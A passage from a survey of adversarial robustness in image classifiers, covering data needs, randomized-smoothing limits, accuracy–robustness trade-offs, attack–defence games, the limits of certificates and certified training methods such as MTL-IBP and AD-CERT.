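Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a counterpart to x₂ in MNIST. This number is presumably a poor guide to whether a handwritten digit in general is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, even after perturbations of 0.4. The model proves only that such features could cause the failure. The evidence that MNIST contains them is that the certified network's robustness carries over to test digits. The networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained on rotated and shifted digits were also less robust at large perturbation limits, as one would expect if more varied data contain fewer such features.

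### How much data robustness needs

A dataset can also be too small to learn a robust classifier from. For any number of training examples, Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct problems for which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no learning algorithm can find a robust one from that many examples.

Suppose a classifier is trained on 1,000 examples, each with 17 numbers and a label of +1 or −1. The first 16 numbers are each +1 or −1 at random, and a randomly chosen table assigns a label to each of their 65,536 combinations. The 17th number is tiny and has the same sign as the label. A classifier that uses only the 17th number is always right without an attack, but an attacker can set that number to zero. The label then has to come from the table. The 1,000 examples cover at most 1.5% of the table,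 and any algorithm can do no better than chance on the rest, so average accuracy under attack is less than 51%. A classifier that had the whole table would withstand any change smaller than 1, because it could round the first 16 numbers back to +1 or −1. Each additional number doubles the size of the table, so the data needed grows exponentially.

Prach and Lampert then looked for the same effect in real images, using networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and an l2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 while keeping total computation fixed. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while extra computation alone helped much less. One of their networks reached 61.7%, so at 5 points per doubling, reaching 90% would take about 50 times as much data. It would probably take more, because on MNIST the gains shrink at high accuracy.

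They also found a counterpart to the tiny 17th number in CIFAR-10 images. Principal component analysis divides images into directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each. After they removed the 512 strongest of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions, only 2% of the variance remained, but an ordinary network still reached 85% test accuracy. A robust classifier can't rely on such faint signals, because a small perturbation can overwrite them. When they kept the 16 strongest directions and the 2,560 weakest, an ordinary network reached 86% and a robust one only 35%.

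The networks had enough capacity. One fitted the CIFAR-10 training images with almost perfect certified accuracy at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius, but did much worse on test images. More images of the same kind would help narrow this gap. But they wouldn't remove overly robust features if, as Tramèr and colleagues suspect, even an unlimited supply of MNIST digits would lack the shapes that the invariance attack produces.

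### Smoothing in high dimensions

Several researchers have proved that randomised smoothing has limits that tighten as the number of input dimensions, d, grows. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, summarise these results and reply to them. Blum and colleagues showed that certifying high-dimensional images can require so much noise that the smoothed classifier becomes trivial. Kumar and colleagues showed that, for certain noise distributions, the largest radius one can certify under the l_p norm shrinks in proportion to

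1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

For the l2 norm, p is 2 and the exponent is zero, so this formula predicts that the radius does not shrink. For the l-infinity norm, 1/p is zero and the radius shrinks as 1/√d, because changing every colour value by ε produces an l2 change of ε√d. An l2 certificate of 0.5 therefore covers an l-infinity change of 2.3 brightness levels in a CIFAR-10 image, but only 0.3 in an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels.

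Ettedgui and colleagues argue that these limits come from the certificates, which use too little information about the classifier. The standard certificate uses only the vote shares under a single noise distribution, so it has to hold for every base classifier with the same shares.

In an extreme case, certification can fail even for a classifier with no decision boundary. Suppose a classifier labels every possible input A, and the noise is uniform within a ball of radius 1. If an attacker shifts the input by 0.05, the ball of noise shifts with it. The certifier has measured only the original ball, so it has to treat every point outside that ball as B. In three dimensions, 96% of the shifted ball overlaps the original, and certification easily succeeds. In 3,072 dimensions, the overlap is only about 17%, so certification fails.

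Ettedgui and colleagues prove that, for cone-shaped boundaries, the gap between the standard certificate and the best possible one widens as the boundary bends more sharply. At the sharpest bends, the gap approaches its maximum as the dimension d grows. They also devised a test for real images. If the standard certificate is the best possible for an image, the winning class's vote share must fall as the ball of noise expands. On CIFAR-10 networks, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. Better certificates are therefore possible for those images, though the test doesn't measure how much larger the radii could be.

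Ettedgui and colleagues propose measuring the classifier with several noise distributions but leaving the noise used for the vote unchanged, so that accuracy is unaffected. With enough distributions, the certificate can come as close as desired to the best possible one. This is computationally infeasible in general, because the method in their proof divides the space around an image into small cubes and measures each one. Cutting every axis of a CIFAR-10 image into just two pieces gives 2³⁰⁷² cubes, a number with 925 digits. Two distributions are enough if the boundary is known to be a cone, but nobody knows this about a real network. Ettedgui and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet implemented these certificates.

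If they are right, the dimension limits apply to one way of certifying smoothed classifiers and not to smoothing itself. Their remedy wouldn't reverse the shrinking of class regions, because that is a change in the predictions. It also wouldn't stop the attacks, because the classifier would still mislabel any input it mislabelled before. Better certificates would enlarge the certified radii for wrong labels as well as right ones.

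### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a more direct argument for a limit on classifiers. It describes a distribution on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much data it learns from.

The label and one strong feature are each +1 or −1, and they match 95% of the time. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 whose mean is a small number η for one class and −η for the other. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, each weak feature alone predicts the label correctly 51% of the time, but their average does so 99.9% of the time.

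The strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on only 1% of all inputs, so it must be right on at least four fifths of that 5%. On those inputs, it has to follow the weak features instead of the strong one.

An attacker with an l-infinity limit of 0.06 can take an ordinary input of class +1 and lower every weak feature by 0.06, which moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The input now looks exactly like one of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong, and the classifier labels such inputs −1 at least four times in five. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

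Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) give a simpler example in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, which introduced the training method TRADES. They split the error under attack into two parts: inputs that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of its boundary. In their example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. The perfect classifier makes no errors without an attack, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has 50% error with or without an attack.

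The striped example shows a problem with the usual robust loss. The attacker's change moves the input into a stripe with a different true label, and the perfect classifier correctly changes its answer, so it would have no errors under the true-label loss. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) constructs other cases in which the best classifier for the usual robust loss differs drastically from the most accurate one. It proposes that the required robustness should vary with the margins between classes in the data. This would not remove the trade-off in Tsipras and colleagues' example, where the classes overlap and nobody who saw only the numbers could distinguish the altered input from a natural one of the other class.

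Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether the classes in real image datasets are that close together. They measured the smallest l-infinity distance between images with different labels. (They left out a few duplicates and very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.)

| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual ε |
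|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Every distance between images with different labels is more than twice the usual ε, so the perturbation balls around them don't overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can then be both accurate and robust if it assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If classes are at least 2r apart, a cat image altered by less than r is still less than r from the original and more than r from any image in another class. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't inherent in image classification.

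Both results can be correct because Tsipras and colleagues assume that the classes overlap, while Yang and colleagues assume that they are separated. The measurements support separation for these datasets, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite sample can't prove it for all the images the datasets represent.

A robust and accurate classifier can also exist without any training method finding it. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof needs every possible member of each class, but a network has only its training images. In their experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% accuracy under attack on training images but 44% on test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was 84%, compared with 94% for an ordinary network, so adversarial training reduced accuracy in practice even if a better classifier exists. In Prach and Lampert's table problem,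 the classes are well separated, but learning a robust classifier takes an impractical amount of data.

Separation between classes in a dataset also doesn't guarantee separation between the classes that people see. MNIST training digits with different labels are at least 0.737 apart in l-infinity distance, so a nearest-member classifier built from them could withstand every change of up to 0.3. Yet a person using an image editor stayed within that limit and changed the label that people gave to 26% of the digits they tried. The classifier would keep the old label on all of these altered digits. If they counted as members of their new classes, the classes would be at most 0.3 apart.

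### Limits on classifiers and limits on norm-based objectives

Some of these conclusions hold for every classifier. A classifier that gives the same answer throughout a ball in which the true label changes must be wrong somewhere in that ball. When classes overlap as they do in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, no design or amount of data removes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Prach and Lampert's theorem covers every learning algorithm, but only on problems constructed to be hard. Their CIFAR-10 results don't show that natural images need exponentially more data.

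The attacks don't establish a general limit on classifiers. Invariance attacks, certificate spoofing and the Certification Aware Attack all end with a wrong label, so none would work on a classifier that gave the same label as people to every input people can label. Such a classifier could not fully meet the usual norm-based objective, because its boundary would follow the human one, which passes within ε of some images. If the system required a certificate of radius ε for every answer, a degradation attack could still make the classifier abstain, but that weakness would come from the requirement, since the classifier's own labels would all be right.

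Nobody has built an image classifier that is both accurate and robust, but Prach and Lampert regard human vision as proof that it is possible. Tsipras and colleagues are more cautious. They note that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. A network that didn't use those features might agree with people more often under attack but score lower on the benchmark.

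## Attack and defence as a game, and where a guarantee stops it

No theorem rules out an image classifier that is both accurate and robust, but researchers have spent years answering each new attack with a new defence and haven't produced one. Game theory partly explains this. If each side only replies to the other's last move, the exchange can go on for ever without either improving.

### Two boundaries and two attacks

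Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, illustrate this with inputs on a line. The two classes are equally common. Every class B input is at 0, and the class A inputs are split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers to choose from. One answers A to the left of a boundary at −0.5, and the other answers A to the right of a boundary at 0.5. Each misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered inputs.

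The attacker moves every A to 0, where both classifiers output B, and then only has to decide whether to move the Bs left to −1 or right to 1. The table shows the resulting error.

| Boundary | Bs moved left | Bs moved right |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |

Suppose the defender starts with the boundary at −0.5. The attacker moves the Bs left, and every answer is wrong. The defender moves the boundary to 0.5, the attacker moves the Bs right instead, the defender moves the boundary back to −0.5, and the cycle repeats.

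The defender can stop the cycle by tossing a coin for each input to decide which classifier to use. Whichever way the attacker moves the Bs, the defender gets half of them wrong, and the total error is 75%. If the attacker also tosses a coin, both classifiers have an error of 75%, so the defender cannot reduce the error by favouring one. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, which makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. It is called mixed because both sides randomise. The attacker may know the odds, but must choose before seeing the defender's toss.

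Meunier and colleagues proved a much more general result. Under mild conditions on the loss, if both sides may randomise, the lowest error the defender can guarantee equals the highest error the attacker can force. The theorem doesn't show that this error is low.

### Eighty rounds of attack and retraining

In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) played the game with real networks. They attacked an MNIST network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), retrained it on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, and repeated these two steps for 80 rounds. The table gives the error at a limit of 0.2. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so 0.2 is a tenth of the full range.

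| Network | First attack | Second attack | 80th attack | New attack on this network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.3% | 21.5% | 8.9% | 93.3% |
| Retrained once | 1.1% | 81.6% | 6.7% | 81.6% |
| Retrained twice | 90.4% | 1.0% | 8.2% | 84.0% |
| After 80 rounds | 8.7% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 13.1% |

The first retraining almost eliminated the errors caused by the first attack. The second retraining did the same for the second attack, but the network became vulnerable to the first attack again. Eighty rounds made the network moderately robust at this limit. At a limit of 0.4, the network after 80 rounds had an error of 3.1% under a new attack but 68.8% under the first one. Testing only against the latest attack would have missed this weakness.

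Hamm and Mehra's remedy is to choose weights that anticipate the attacker's reply. If u stands for the weights, Z for the attacked images and f for the average loss, the defender's goal is

min over u of max over Z of f(u, Z).

They couldn't compute the inner maximum, so they approximated it with a single gradient step. Taking into account how that step changes with the weights is equivalent to minimising

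f(u, Z) + (γ/2) ‖∂f/∂Z‖²,

where γ depends on the size of the step. The second term penalises weights that let the loss rise steeply when the images change, since the next attack would exploit them. The resulting network's error under the worst of the FGSM attacks was 8.5% at a limit of 0.2 and 22.1% at 0.4, compared with 13.1% and 68.8% for the network after 80 rounds.

They then trained a small neural network to produce the perturbations. With perturbations limited to 0.2, this network raised the error of the minimax-trained classifier to 95.6%. A classifier trained against the attacking network instead had an error of 1.0% under that attack and 10.9% under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, however, classifiers trained this way remained very vulnerable to gradient attacks.

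The remedy therefore prepares a classifier for the best attack of one kind. The maximum in the formula is taken over every point in the perturbation ball, and neither kind of attack finds it reliably. Raghunathan and colleagues avoided this by replacing the maximum with an upper bound on it.

### Retraining that never settles

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved that alternating between attack and retraining may never converge, even for a linear classifier (*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, 2022). They call a feature non-robust if its average value for each class is no further from zero than the attacker's limit ε.

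Suppose a feature averages 0.02 for class +1 and −0.02 for class −1, and ε is 0.05. An ordinary classifier gives this feature a positive weight. The attacker subtracts 0.05 from it on inputs of class +1, which lowers the average to −0.03, and adds 0.05 on inputs of class −1, which raises the average to 0.03. The averages have switched signs, so a classifier retrained on the altered data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker now adds 0.05 to the original inputs of class +1, which raises their average to 0.07, and the next classifier's weight is positive again. If there are enough features of this kind and training penalises large weights strongly enough, the weights never settle.

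The same game has an equilibrium in which neither side randomises and the classifier gives non-robust features no weight. The defender can find such a classifier by writing the worst perturbation as a formula in the weights and minimising the resulting loss directly. Interval bounds are exact for a linear classifier, so certified training with IBP would minimise the same worst-case loss.

In this proof, the defender finds the best possible weights in every round, whereas practical adversarial training makes one small update per batch of attacked images. Balcan and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't show that adversarial training of a deep network must cycle, although they also observed non-convergence in experiments.

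### Randomised defenders

A small change in the attacker's incentives can remove the stable solution. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who incurs a small penalty, either for each altered input or for the size of the change. This attacker leaves an input alone if no permitted change would alter its label.

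When the attacker is penalised for each altered input, it moves all the class +1 inputs within ε of the boundary to the other side, leaving only a few class −1 inputs in the strip they came from. The best classifier for the altered data therefore labels the whole strip −1. This shifts the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues proved that no pair of fixed strategies is stable in this game, and that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of classifiers has a better worst case. Balcan and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, faces no penalty and perturbs inputs even when this doesn't change the prediction.

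On CIFAR-10, a mixture that Pinot and colleagues built kept 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training, though neither figure is a guarantee.

Their mixture draws one classifier at random for each query and returns its answer, so the same image can receive different labels. Randomised smoothing takes a vote instead, and an exact vote always gives the same label. The smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues is therefore a fixed strategy, apart from sampling error.

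In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Pal and Vidal (2020) found an equilibrium for a different method that they also call randomised smoothing. In their game, the attacker and defender simultaneously add a vector each, of l2 norm at most ε, to the input. The attacker can choose a different vector for each input. The defender doesn't know the original input or its label, and must either use the same vector for every input or draw it from a single distribution.

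If the decision boundary near every input is flat, the attacker's best reply to any defence is to move the input by ε straight towards the boundary. The defender's best reply is to choose among the changes that protect the largest possible share of inputs, φ, against every permitted attack. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, and the defender keeps the correct label on a share φ of inputs. This share can be small because, with a single flat boundary, any change that moves the inputs of one class away from the boundary moves those of the other class towards it.

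Pal and Vidal tested the defence on all 45 pairs of MNIST digits. It raised approximate accuracy from 53% to 71% against the equilibrium attack and from 72% to 94% against PGD. The theorem requires that no input lie within 2ε of a bend in the boundary. Pal and Vidal consider this requirement reasonable because the bends take up no volume in the input space. However, the region within 2ε of a bend does take up volume, and it could contain many images.

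### Automated attacks on published defences

The cycle also depends on how much work a new attack takes. Researchers have usually broken defences by hand, and attacking a new one could take months. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models could do this work on their own. The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified ones from a course for people learning to break defences. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its accuracy on clean images.

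The researchers' attack program led the language model through four stages: running the defence, making it differentiable, attacking it with FGSM, and extending this to a multi-step attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the published code. Of the 51 implementations, it got 31 running in the required form, made 22 differentiable, and broke 11 (21%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but far fewer of the published implementations (the paper gives both six and nine). No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't contain.

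The cost ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, and evaluating all 75 took between 24 and 56 hours on one graphics card. Attacks that break some of the defences had already been published, but giving a model the relevant attack paper didn't significantly improve its results. Carlini and colleagues caution that a successful attack doesn't prove a defence is broken, since they may have run some defences with poor settings.

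These results describe models from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what later ones can do. Even so, an attempt that costs a few dollars can be repeated against every new defence. If a defence has no proof, such attempts can lower its measured accuracy. A sound certificate prevents them from lowering accuracy below the certified figure, as long as the attack stays within the certificate's limits.

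### What a certificate fixes

To see why, suppose the defender in the game on a line has a third classifier, which labels every point B. It gets every A wrong and every B right however the attacker moves them, so its error is 50% in both columns of the table. The defender no longer needs to know or guess the attacker's next move, and the cycle stops. No classifier can guarantee a lower error, because the attacker can also move every A to 0 and leave the Bs there, which makes the two classes indistinguishable.

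The third classifier has a valid certificate at every radius, but it is right only half the time. A guarantee requires this low accuracy here because the classes are only 1 apart and the attacker can move inputs by 1. When the classes are further apart, a classifier can be both certified and accurate.

Mangal and colleagues state the general guarantee as a theorem. If an attacker can change each input by at most ε, the classifier's expected accuracy can't fall below its certified accuracy at ε, whatever method the attacker uses. For example, one of Prach and Lampert's networks had a certified accuracy of 61.7% on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 36/255. That figure comes from 10,000 test images, and by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, it is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence.

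The theorem assumes that inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart and that no change of size ε alters the true label. Invariance attacks exploit cases where the second assumption is false.

An attacker can also use changes that the certificate doesn't cover. *Position* (Cullen et al.) works out how far a certificate for one norm extends to another. An l-infinity certificate of 8/255 covers a change of 8 brightness levels to every colour value, but not a change of 9 levels to a single one. It therefore guarantees an l2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03, even though the largest change it covers on a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 size of 1.7. Such certificates are also unlikely to cover a slight rotation or sideways shift of the image.

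An attacker can also target the program that computes the certificate. Tobler and colleagues point out that the bug in the Lipschitz certifier they examined can survive robust training. An attacker could publish a network with suitably chosen weights, and someone who trained it further for robustness could still get false certificates.

### Repeating one mistake

Certified accuracy is an average over naturally occurring images, each of which the attacker may alter slightly. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) describes an easier method for an attacker who can choose the images. The attacker submits ordinary test images until the classifier gets one wrong, then submits that image repeatedly.

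An attacker needs 50 attempts on average to find an image that a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate gets wrong. If the attacker may submit 10,000 images, the remaining 9,950 can all be copies of that image, for a total error of 99.51%. To keep the error under this attack to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about 0.01%.

Goodfellow includes certified defences in this criticism because they too have a fixed boundary. Their higher error on clean images makes the search shorter. The best certified network in De Bartolomeis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison at 4/255 got 45% of clean images wrong, so an attacker would need only two or three attempts. If the wrong label is certified, the attacker can also get past a filter that blocks exact duplicates, because every image inside the certified ball gets the same wrong label.

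Randomising the classifier doesn't solve the problem if the probability of each answer to a given image stays the same. The attacker has to try each image several times to estimate how often the classifier gets it wrong, but can then keep using the image with the highest error rate. If the correct class isn't the most likely answer for an image, the error rate on that image is at least 50%.

How much this matters depends on the application. Someone who tries to fool a face recognition system at a guarded entrance risks arrest with every failed attempt, unless they can practise on a copy of the system. By contrast, a person faking a photograph can upload many candidates to a detector from anonymous accounts and spread the one that passes. Even a detector with 99% accuracy may give little protection, and having passed it could make the fake more convincing.

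Goodfellow proposes a classifier that keeps changing after deployment, so that an attacker who exploits a mistake once may not be able to exploit it again. He presents this as a research direction, not a finished defence, and acknowledges that nobody can yet verify in advance that such updates will be reliable. The proposal also fits poorly with certification, because a certificate applies to one set of weights and the operator would need to certify the network again after every change.

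### The dispute over security

Researchers disagree about whether certificates make a system more secure. *Position* (Cullen et al.) argues that a certificate can't show whether someone has tampered with an input, because clean and attacked inputs can both have one. As an extreme case, it describes a smoothed classifier that gives the same class 75% of the vote at every possible input, so every input is certified even though the prediction tells the user nothing about it.

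Mangal and colleagues appear to prove the opposite. Another of their theorems states that if a system abstains unless it can certify the received input at radius ε, and the attacker changed that input by at most ε, then any input the system answers is not an adversarial example.

The two results are compatible. The theorem guarantees that an attacker who stayed within this limit didn't change the prediction, though it may have been wrong from the start. *Position* accepts that attacks of this size don't change the prediction. The disagreement is over whether a user can rely on attackers staying within the limit, which certificate spoofing exceeds.

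Mangal and colleagues defend the limit as a minimum requirement. A classifier that fails under tiny changes isn't safe to use where attackers might be present, though resisting them doesn't by itself make it safe. They also argue that nobody can formally define similarity between images in general. A second network could judge it, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Methods developed for norms can extend to some other changes, for instance by limiting the angle through which an attacker may rotate an image.

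They also argue that a guarantee needn't make a classifier inaccurate or slow to certify. They cite a proof by Leino that whenever the classes are far enough apart, some function labels every input correctly and lets a simple Lipschitz check compute the exact distance to its boundary. They acknowledge that such a function may be hard to learn and require a larger network than robustness alone would. Certifying networks that weren't trained for it is much less practical. On one small adversarially trained network, leading methods could take five minutes per image and still finish on only about 80% of the images.

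Cullen and his co-authors see the main danger in how people interpret the word "certified". An operator who believes a system is immune to attack may drop other security measures. They answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by arguing that overconfidence could outweigh the benefit. This is plausible, but they present no study of how operators respond to certificates.

They propose restricting access to certificates and treating a radius as one piece of evidence in an organisation's wider risk assessment. They also suggest studying how explanations affect users' confidence in certificates, as researchers have done for differential privacy, a method for limiting what published statistics reveal about individuals.

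They also want researchers to report time, memory and scope for parallel computation in a way that lets users compare methods. An existing verification competition does this for bound-based methods but leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz certificates. A radius also has to be interpreted in the context of its dataset, because an l2 radius of 2 might cover many other images in one dataset and none in another. They call for tests on more varied datasets and for certificates that cover several norms or other kinds of change, such as edits to text. Finally, they recommend shared, openly audited code, following the example of OpenDP, a differential privacy project that checks both its programs and its proofs.

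Most of these proposals would be useful even if Mangal and colleagues are right about the value of certification, because they would help users understand a guarantee and check that the software delivers it. But they wouldn't by themselves keep an attacker within ε, which the guarantee requires.

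## Changes to training and what they have achieved

Training can move the decision boundary, whereas keeping certificates private or auditing their code leaves it in place, so the classifier keeps making the same mistakes. Researchers have proposed changes to training for several of the faults that attackers exploit, but most report only clean accuracy, accuracy under ordinary attacks and certified accuracy, so it is unclear how the new networks would fare against invariance attacks or spoofing.

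### Rotated and shifted digits

The two-class model of Tramèr and colleagues suggests a remedy for overly robust features such as x₂, which predicts the dataset's labels but doesn't determine the true class. A defender who knows that x₂ and the weak features shouldn't matter can give them random values in every training example. A classifier that follows x₂ then falls from 95.5% accuracy to 50%, while one that follows x₁, which does determine the true class, keeps 100% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.4.

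At a limit of 0.99, the attacker can reverse x₁ as well, so no classifier can score above 50% after this change. The low score is useful because the defender can tell from it that attacks of this size alter the true label. The defender could not see this on the original data, where the x₂ classifier scored high.

For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues chose rotation and sideways shifts as the changes that shouldn't affect a digit's label. During training, their attacker applied small amounts of both and then added an l-infinity perturbation, with limits from 0 to 0.4. As in the model, good robust accuracy was harder to reach at larger limits. The networks matched human labels on invariance examples more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts, but those trained at large limits still matched them less often than an undefended network.

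This test may overstate how well the method works. The program that produces the invariance examples also works by rotating and shifting training digits, so the training resembled the attack. The defender also has to list the harmless changes in advance, which is much harder for photographs than for digits.

### Training on both kinds of attack

Rauter and colleagues put invariance examples into the training data. They used the 500 program-made examples that their judges had labelled, and tested the networks on the 100 handmade ones. They either retrained a finished network on the 500 examples or mixed them with 1,000 fresh PGD examples in every round of adversarial training.

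| Training | Clean digits | PGD attack, l-infinity 0.3 | Handmade invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary, then invariance examples | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Retraining the adversarially trained network on invariance examples undid much of its resistance to PGD. Training on PGD and invariance examples together gave a better compromise, although accuracy under PGD was about ten points lower than with adversarial training alone. The jointly trained network would have the highest average accuracy if invariance examples made up between about 43% and 90% of the attacks and PGD examples made up the rest.

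No network in the table did better on the handmade examples than the one with ordinary training. Adding invariance examples to that network's training lowered its score by two points. Joint training reversed part of the loss from adversarial training, but it didn't make the network better at classifying altered digits than ordinary training did. With only 100 test images, differences of a few points could be chance.

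When Rauter and colleagues used the program's labels instead of the human ones, the retrained adversarial network agreed with people on only 28.0% of the handmade examples, and its accuracy under PGD fell to 17.4%. A defender therefore needs people to label the examples, which limits how many it is practical to use.

They also point to an earlier attempt to counter excessive invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues added a maximum-likelihood term to the usual loss, but didn't report how well the resulting networks withstood ordinary perturbations.

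Certified training can't adopt the mixed recipe unchanged. If an invariance example lies inside the ball around a training image, the certificate requires the model to give it the same label as that image, but the mixed training data label it differently. The defender would have to lower the limit for that image or leave part of its ball out of the certificate.

### Losses that mix attacks with bounds

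Interval bounds often push the boundary further away than robustness requires. To reduce this excess, a defender can give the bound less weight during training. One widely used loss, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

L = (1 − α) L_attack + α L_IBP.

L_attack is the loss at the point an attack finds, L_IBP is the loss computed from the interval bounds, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives pure IBP.

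In the one-pixel network from earlier, the true worst-case loss for the A was 0.64, and the interval bounds put it at 0.74. With α = 0.5, MTL-IBP gives 0.69, which halves the excess. A related method, SABR, reduces the excess by applying IBP only to a smaller box, placed around the attack's result and inside the original ball. For the same A, a box half the original size runs from 0.6 to 0.7. Its lowest possible margin is 0, which also gives a loss of 0.69.

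Neither loss is a true upper bound in general, because the attack may miss the worst point and the smaller box may not contain it. A separate verifier therefore has to provide the proof after training. Current verifiers use branch and bound. Where an unstable neuron makes the bounds too loose, they split the problem into one case with the neuron on and one with it off, and bound each separately. This is far more precise than IBP, but its running time grows exponentially in the worst case.

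The 2026 method AD-CERT, introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces the attack term with guidance from a second network. This teacher has the same architecture and has already been through adversarial training. The loss becomes

L = (1 − α) KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x′)) + α L_IBP,

where x is the original image, x′ is the attacked one, and P stands for a network's class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's and is zero when they match.

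The teacher's probabilities limit how confident the student should be. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, the KL term is smallest when the student's score for cat exceeds its score for dog by ln 9, or about 2.2. The usual attack loss keeps falling as this lead grows, so matching the teacher removes one incentive for ever larger leads. The published accuracies don't show whether it also brings the boundary closer to where people would put it.

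### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table shows results that *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compiled for CIFAR-10 under l-infinity perturbations. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Method | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| CC-DIST (also uses a robust teacher) | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
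| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| SortNet (special 1-Lipschitz design) | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% |

Mixing attacks with bounds has clearly succeeded at 2/255, where AD-CERT gains almost 12 points of clean accuracy and 9 points of certified accuracy over pure IBP. At 8/255 it gains 5 points of clean accuracy but only about half a point of certified accuracy. Certified accuracy at this limit has hardly improved for ordinary ReLU networks, and SortNet's unusual architecture does better than any of the new losses.

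The differences among the newest methods are too small to show clearly which is best. AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 8/255 is 35.84% in one of the paper's tables and 35.60% in another, a gap nearly as large as its lead over CC-DIST. The abstract's claimed advantage of up to 5.40 points over CC-DIST's approach comes from a rerun at 2/255 in which CC-DIST reached 59.80%, almost five points below its published result. The paper suggests that most of this discrepancy comes from using a different teacher.

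Training a network to be certifiable still lowers its accuracy at the larger limit, 8/255. The teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified none of the images it tried. The student could be certified, but its clean accuracy was 20 points lower and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 5 points lower.

A smaller excess in the training loss should leave less unwanted invariance, but the evidence for AD-CERT consists of clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy. All three use the original labels, so excess invariance would not show up in any of them. They also don't count certificates for wrong labels.

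Branch and bound can take minutes per image, which is acceptable for measuring accuracy on a test set, but a system that certifies every input as it arrives would need a time limit. An attacker might then look for small changes that make the verifier exceed it. Pure IBP avoids this problem because computing its bounds takes about as long as two ordinary runs of the network, but it certifies fewer images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

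### Bounds as an aid to adversarial training

De Palma and colleagues instead used the same losses to find out whether bounds could make a network more robust against actual attacks, regardless of whether anyone could certify that robustness.

They mainly aimed to prevent catastrophic overfitting, a failure of adversarial training that uses one-step attacks to save compute. The network stays accurate under the one-step attack, but its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, this collapse came about halfway through a 30-pass training run with perturbations limited to 8/255, and by the third pass with a limit of 24/255. Adding a bound to the loss prevented it at both limits.

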